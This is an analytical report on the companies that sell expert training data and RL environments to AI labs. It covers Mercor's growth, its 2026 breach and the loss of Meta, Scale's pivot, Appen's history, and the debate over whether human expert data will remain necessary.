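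Foody's figure suggests that Mercor is not a main supplier to China. One per cent of its $2 billion run rate is $20 million a year, or 4% of the Forbes estimate. If both numbers are right, at least 96% of the money goes to other companies. But Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win more customers there, including Chinese model developers.

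American labs have a particular reason to care about ready-made products, because a supplier can adapt an environment and sell it again. Forbes reports that standard datasets may save Chinese labs time they would otherwise spend testing different approaches to training. If an American lab's order gave the supplier the idea for a product, a competitor that bought it could benefit from the lab's research without seeing its files. It is unclear whether this has happened, and a supplier could prevent it by keeping commissioned work and catalogue products strictly separate.

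Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman from Texas, said in August 2026 that companies should give up this work if they want US government contracts, King reports. He objected in particular to helping companies that the Pentagon has designated as Chinese military companies. Such a rule would probably help Scale, which sells to government agencies and isn't on ChinaTalk's list.

### Mercor loses Meta

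Hackers breached Mercor in March 2026. Meta paused all work with the company indefinitely, according to two sources in WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026), while other large labs reconsidered theirs. OpenAI continued its projects but began investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data, according to Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*. Anthropic also investigated. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports a class action covering more than 40,000 people.

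Some contractors lost income immediately. Mercor reportedly told those on Meta projects that they could not log hours during the pause and gave them no clear restart date, according to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*. They had no part in the breach, and as independent contractors they had little protection when the work stopped.

It was unclear at the time how much the hackers had learned about the labs' methods. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* treats the breach as a matter of national competition, on the grounds that expert datasets are a large part of why American models keep improving. If so, a theft from one supplier could weaken the advantage of several labs at once. Using several suppliers limits how much data a lab can lose in a single breach but gives hackers more places to attack.

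Meta had still not resumed its work with Mercor by 22 July, according to 茄子. Earlier that month, Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported that Mercor had lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, but still listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers. Mercor's run rate doubled between February and June, even though the breach and the start of Meta's pause fell in that period.

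This was a much milder reaction than Scale faced in 2025. One likely reason is that Mercor can fix its security, whereas Scale could not undo Meta's investment. Labs may also have found Mercor harder to replace at short notice, especially for specialized work. Meta, the only large customer known to have stopped working with Mercor, could do so more easily than most because it already owned almost half of Scale.

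### Scale looks for other customers

Scale has responded to its losses by relying less on labs. While it was laying off staff in July 2025, it planned to hire for its enterprise and government divisions. Its choice of Francis deSouza, who started as chief executive on 10 August 2026, also fits this shift. He had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud, and Dina reports that he told Axios companies see the potential of AI "but they want help realising that potential". Scale now builds custom AI systems for large organizations and has recently signed the Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher.

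Scale shrank its data business again in December, laying off dozens of people from the frontier data team. Business Insider first reported the cuts on 3 December. Joe Osborne, a spokesperson, said Scale was "continuing to invest in our frontier data business" and was restructuring the team to "better serve the evolving needs of our AI lab and ...".

The layoffs fit Scale's planned shift from data to applications better than they fit an attempt to win back the labs. Scale could still be attempting that, since a company can cut jobs and still invest in the same business, for example if it needs fewer project managers and more engineers to build environments.

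Scale as a whole has not shrunk much since the first round of layoffs. If 200 people were 14% of its staff in July 2025, about 1,230 remained afterwards, and Faisal puts the full-time headcount at roughly 1,300 in mid-2026. Scale is aiming for more than $1 billion in revenue in 2026, which is above its reported 2024 revenue but well below the $1.5 billion run rate it had reached by the end of that year. The new customers may therefore only be replacing the revenue Scale lost when the labs pulled back.

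## Are expert data marketplaces lasting businesses or a passing phase?

Mercor and its rivals will last only if labs keep needing human experts and the companies keep a good share of what labs pay for them. Demand for experts looks fairly safe for the next few years. The companies' profits are much more doubtful, because labs could spend more on expertise every year while the companies keep less of the money.

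### Will labs keep needing experts?

Sceptics expect AI models to take over writing the tasks and scoring the answers. One sceptic, Kyle Corbitt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, thinks a shortage of that power may keep human labelling going for a while, but that compute will probably dominate in the long run, according to Web Directions' podcast summary *The RL Fine-Tuning Playbook*. Mercor's critics see human data as a transitional stage, according to selinasstack. They point to Constitutional AI, an Anthropic training method that reportedly needed only a limited number of human examples because the model generated the rest.

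Some developers already make the kind of product that Mercor and Surge sell in-house. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese model, describes AI agents that built thousands of simulated workplaces, filled them with files and databases, fixed the inconsistencies and then wrote tasks to suit each one. The agents didn't have to work out what professionals do, because the developers began with a survey of common professional tasks. DeepSeek has a similar system for producing tasks in batches, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the model's ability to construct them as "far from perfect".

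*APT* (2026) challenges the experts more directly. It found that automatically built training data gave better average results than a set curated by human experts on all four image models tested. The paper suggests this is because software can diagnose each model's weaknesses, which experts struggle to anticipate. The result may not carry over to Mercor's main fields, though, because judging a picture is probably easier to automate than judging a merger agreement.

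Machines can produce simple training data far more cheaply than people can. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared equal budgets spent on human and machine-made preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better. For general helpfulness, a machine-made pair cost about one cent and a human one an estimated $1.30. Three small open models got most of their improvement from a few hundred dollars of machine-made data, then levelled off or got worse. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, when it overtook machine-made data on two of the three models, and it never caught up on summarizing.

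The study used crowdworker prices and small models, so it is weak evidence about a surgeon writing a rubric for a frontier lab. The levelling off is more relevant, because a lab near the frontier has a reason to pay for human data if machine-made data stops improving models while good human data keeps helping. But a single small model generated all the machine-made data in this study, and the gains might have levelled off at a higher point with a stronger one.

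Edwin Chen of Surge is a prominent defender of human data. He expects human feedback to stay useful as models improve, with synthetic data as a supplement, according to Buteau's summary of his interviews. He told Weights & Biases, a maker of AI development tools, why he thinks synthetic data is often overrated. In December 2025, he told Lenny's Newsletter that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking, was still a decade away. Chen has built his company on these beliefs and has a large financial stake in them.

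Snorkel AI's history is better evidence for his case than his own statements are. Snorkel started in 2019 with software that automated much of the labelling. In 2025 it switched to selling finished datasets, and it now relies on tens of thousands of human experts to write training tasks, according to *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). It evidently found that it could make more money by selling human work than by automating it.

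Research on rubrics also offers some evidence that experts remain useful. *RubricBench* (2026) had AI models judge answers using either their own rubrics or human-written ones. The human rubrics improved results by about 26%, and the gain was similar for small models and the strongest ones tested. The models could apply good criteria but were bad at writing their own. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

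*AdaRubric* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. Five experts rated machine-made rubrics between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5, and expert-designed ones between 4.4 and 4.6. But the machine-made rubrics sometimes missed edge cases, such as how an agent should handle a website's test for bots. The two studies may differ because a rubric can look nearly as good as an expert's and still lead to the wrong verdict in the unusual cases that a lab most wants its model to learn.

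Mercor has reported that AI and human graders agreed 89% of the time on its APEX benchmark, according to *揭秘Mercor* (周一笑, 2026), a Chinese profile of the company. That is high compared with agreement between people. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, which used a different task, two people choosing the better of two answers agreed 80% of the time on helpfulness and 60% on summaries. The 89% figure threatens people paid to grade answers one at a time much more than those who write the criteria, because the AI grader was using rubrics that experts had written.

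Writing criteria that a machine can apply takes a lot of work. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Surge staff including Chen, gives the example of a poem that had to "avoid alliteration". The AI grader counted the phrase "his heart" as alliteration, so the criterion had to specify repeated stressed consonants. Surge's experts grade a reference answer by hand and rewrite any criterion on which the AI grader wrongly disagrees with them. They then alter the answer to check that the grader's verdict changes too.

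Surge trained a small model on 1,000 tasks made this way. The share of criteria the model met on tasks it had not seen rose by 15.5 percentage points, and its scores on two outside tests rose by 8.4 and 10.1 points. These figures compare the model before and after this training, so they don't show how much of the gain cheaper, machine-written rubrics would have produced.

If training on business writing and scheduling makes a model better at other tasks, labs need fewer examples of those tasks, which could reduce demand for expert data. Foody argues the opposite in his November 2026 announcement, saying that the United States has more than 800 occupations, each with work on which nobody has yet tested the models. That many occupations must include a lot of manual jobs, and the remaining demand depends on how much training for one job helps a model with others. Training on an accountant's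 tasks, for example, may improve a model's auditing a lot but help very little with nursing.

Mercor's benchmark *APEX-Agents* (2026) drew on 256 experts for 480 tasks, mostly in consulting, banking and law. At that rate of about 85 experts per profession, covering 800 occupations once would take roughly 68,000 people, a little over twice as many as Mercor has at work in a week. That project would be large but finite, so a permanent business needs labs to keep buying harder tasks as models master the old ones. Labs have done so until now, and models still fail at enough professional work for this to continue for some years. The work will probably move towards fewer, better experts, with software doing more of the grading and routine task writing.

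### Labs could do the work themselves

In its customer guide, Mercor argues against relying on outside vendors. It says data has become core intellectual property, so it "increasingly makes sense" to build the collection process in-house. Mercor also warns that many vendors have leaked data. It had its own breach in March 2026, after writing the guide.

According to the guide, a lab that does everything itself has to keep a larger permanent team and constantly find, vet, manage and dismiss contractors. Mercor's Open Box is meant to spare the lab that work. The arrangement is sensible for the lab but risky for Mercor, because a lab that owns the process, sees every expert's profile and measures each one's work has learned most of what it needs to hire the best of them directly.

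In-house data work can go badly wrong, as it did at Meta. According to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026), the 6,500-person unit was in open revolt in June 2026, partly because Meta had drafted elite engineers into it to label data. Staff called the unit "the gulag", and the chief technology officer described the reorganization as "atrocious". The revolt came about three months after Meta paused its work with Mercor, but it is unclear whether the two were connected.

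DeepSeek found an easier method. It builds coding tasks partly from records of its employees' and partners' sessions with coding agents, keeping the complex ones and those where the model did badly, so employees produce training material by doing their jobs. This works for coding because AI companies employ many programmers, but it would not work for cardiology. In-house data is therefore a bigger threat to suppliers that depend on software engineers, such as Turing, than to those with a good supply of doctors and lawyers.

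### What happened to Appen

Sceptics often compare Mercor with Appen, an Australian company founded in 1996 that supplies data from a large crowd of contractors. According to selinasstack, Appen was worth about $4.5 billion at its peak in 2020 and later fell to about $140 million. It had depended heavily on Google, which Appen (2025) says ended their services agreement effective March 2024.

Business News Australia's *Appen shares rise 24pc as AI firm recovers from collapsed Google deal* values Appen's Google contract at $82.8 million, or about 30% of annual revenue. Appen's *FY24 results and FY25 outlook* (2025) reports revenue of $234.3 million for 2024, down 14.2%. That implies revenue of about $273 million in 2023, of which the contract would have been 30%.

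Appen survived the loss of Google as a customer. Its *FY25 results and FY26 outlook* (2026) reports 2025 revenue of $230.8 million, well above the $155 million or so that selinasstack expected. Revenue from its Chinese division rose 75% to $102.9 million. Revenue from the rest of the business fell 21% to $127.9 million even with Google excluded from the comparison, so losing Google was not its only problem. New generative AI projects helped that part of the business grow again at the end of the year, and Appen forecast total revenue of $270 million to $300 million for 2026.

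Appen most resembles Mercor in its dependence on a few very large customers who buy contractors' work and can leave quickly. Appen claims a crowd of more than a million people in over 200 countries, but neither that nor its gross margin protected it. The margin was 40.3% in 2025, higher than Mercor's 33% and calculated in much the same way, as revenue minus payments to the crowd. Appen still made a net loss of $21.8 million after paying its staff and other costs.

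Mercor resembles Appen less in the work it sells. Appen grew on simpler tasks, such as rating search results, that models can increasingly do, while Mercor sells work that models still do badly. Mercor has also kept growing since it lost Meta, but during a boom, when other labs were spending more. Appen lost a big customer while demand for its older work was also falling, and Mercor hasn't faced that combination yet.

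### New suppliers and new products

Newcomers can enter this market quickly. Snorkel reached a run rate of $375 million in September 2026, less than a year after launching its new data service. Its run rate had grown more than 18-fold, which implies that it started from roughly $20 million. AfterQuery already appears alongside Mercor and Surge on lists of the big labs' suppliers.

Ooak, a Paris start-up, grew even faster relative to its size. According to *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (Shao, 2026), the company had three people in June 2026 and now has about 30, with a run rate above $100 million. Ooak calculated the run rate from only two months of sales, so one or two big orders could account for much of it. Even so, micro1 was about that size a year earlier.

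Corbitt says labs prefer a variety of environment suppliers because they don't want all their training signals to share the same quirks, which gives them a technical reason to welcome newcomers. Experts also sign up with several platforms, so a supplier can't easily keep labs or experts to itself. selinasstack compares Mercor with Instacart, an American grocery delivery service that keeps only about 10% of what customers spend because it depends on a few large supermarket chains. Uber, which deals with millions of separate drivers, keeps about 27%.

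So far, competition doesn't appear to have forced prices down, since Mercor's gross margin rose while all these companies were entering the market. Suppliers don't have to cut prices when labs want more data than anyone can deliver. If labs' spending stops growing, the same number of suppliers will be competing for fixed budgets, and Mercor's margin is likely to come under pressure.

Labs are also buying a different product from the one Mercor built its business on. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the year from September 2025. Mascorro and Casado (2026), in *Investing in Deeptune*, describe a shift away from fixed datasets labelled by people. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that had just invested in Deeptune, which builds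 such environments, so they had a strong incentive to promote the shift.

Environments need realistic material, so micro1 has committed $1 billion to buying company data. Constantin reports that it wants operating procedures, customer records, project histories and records of how teams make decisions, and that it bid for Spirit Airlines' records in September. Ooak licenses emails, chats and project files, usually from companies with 50 to 500 employees, and pays $50,000 to $1 million per deal. About 70 organizations have signed up. Ooak gives each person an invented name and uses it in every email and file, so that a lab can still follow a decision through them.

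Such records can replace some of what an expert provides. Ooak can link an inventory order to the record showing whether the goods reached the warehouse, so the model's output can be checked against that result without anyone writing an answer. But records usually show what people did and how it turned out, not whether a better decision was available. Someone with experience still has to judge that, and micro1 itself describes business as full of "exceptions that require judgment".

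Shao reports talk of a bubble among these data brokers, since a lab may need fewer records if its models can apply what they learn to related work. Pierre-Louis Vouteau, Ooak's chief executive, replies that the difficult part is extracting the records, removing personal details and reconstructing the workflow. He also expects more companies to want their own models as training gets easier. Ooak has started training small models to learn which records to recommend to labs. This could give it an advantage over a plain broker, though a lab could run the same test.

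### Mercor's plan

Mercor is trying to own more of the product. In February 2026 it bought Sepal AI, which makes training data, evaluations and environments, according to *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI* (2026), a notice from Orrick, a law firm that advised on the deal. Its acquisition of Deeptune followed in July. Foody (2026), in *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, divides an environment into the software where the work happens, the tasks, and the checks that decide whether the model succeeded. Mercor's experts already wrote the tasks and checks, and the acquisition added the software.

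Mercor was already one of Deeptune's customers, and Foody was an early investor, so he knew the product well. He used to say that tests were scarce, but now says that environments are. If he is right, Mercor had to make this kind of purchase, because recruiting experts was no longer enough. But Mercor risks moving into software just as it gets cheaper to copy. The agents behind MiMo-V2.6 already build simulated workplaces by the thousand.

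Fortune (2026) reports that Foody claims Mercor leads the market for environments and counts all of the "Magnificent Seven" technology companies except Tesla as customers. He was probably including past customers too, since Meta is one of the seven and its work with Mercor was still on hold at the time.

Mercor publishes benchmarks such as APEX, which advertise its experts and show customers where models fail. Mercor can then offer to fix those failures. It now takes the same approach with ordinary companies. Riley reports that Mercor builds each business a private benchmark based on the business's own standards, then uses the results to train a model for it. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, which invested in the November round, expects demand to spread beyond the labs as open models become good enough for companies to build on.

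Foody's own argument points to a weakness in this plan. He says that a model needs to know both how people generally do a task and how a particular company does it. Mercor's experts can supply the general knowledge, but the customer's own employees know how their company works. Mercor would therefore have to earn its fee mainly through its tools and methods, where it competes with Scale and the labs themselves.

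Mercor's forecasts to investors assume that the plan succeeds on a huge scale. The forecasts come from 茄子 and 周一笑's summary of the company's leaked fundraising documents.

| Measure | 2026 | Forecast for 2027 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross revenue | $2 billion run rate (June) | | Nearly $69 billion |
| Gross margin | 33% (second quarter) | 46% | 56% |
| Share from foundation-model makers | About 91% (first half) | | Less than a third |
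| Share from Fortune 2000 companies | | | 57% |

From June 2026 to the middle of 2030 is four years, so the yearly growth needed is:

(69 / 2)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 1.42

Revenue would have to grow by about 142% a year for four years. Mercor grew faster than that over the past year, but from a much smaller base. It forecasts growth from $2 billion to $2.8 billion in the second half of 2026, which is equivalent to 96% a year. Growth would have to speed up after slowing, which large companies rarely manage.

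The forecast also implies about $39 billion a year from Fortune 2000 companies, an average of nearly $20 million each. In the first half of 2026, all of Mercor's customers other than foundation-model makers paid it about $55 million. If labs accounted for just under a third of the total, they would be paying Mercor up to $23 billion a year, more than twelve times their annualized spending in June.

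Mercor would find these margins hard to reach by supplying labour. If contractor pay were the only direct cost, a 56% margin would mean charging about $216 for an hour that pays the expert $95, a markup of 127%. No lab with several other suppliers would accept that for ordinary staffing. To reach 56%, Mercor would need to sell mostly software, environments and data that it can make once and sell many times. A 46% margin in 2027 is more believable, given how much the margin rose in 2026, but it also depends on Mercor quickly changing what it sells.

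### What the other five are doing

Surge is making a similar move with less change to its business. According to AI Engineer's company profile, it now offers rubrics, ready-made datasets and environments, including CoreCraft, a simulated customer-support organization. Because Surge has always sold finished data, it can use more software and less labour without explaining a new fee to customers. But it still depends on labs wanting a great deal of human judgment, as Chen expects them to.

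Scale's turn towards businesses and governments protects it if labs buy less data, but gives up some of the growth if they buy more. micro1 has made the riskiest bet, on company records, and has used borrowed money to do it. It also runs a robotics lab, in a field with far less training material online. Handshake already recreates workplaces for labs, and could fall back on its recruiting site if the AI work ended. Turing has branched out but is still strongest in programming, where labs have the most in-house staff and the best automatic checks.
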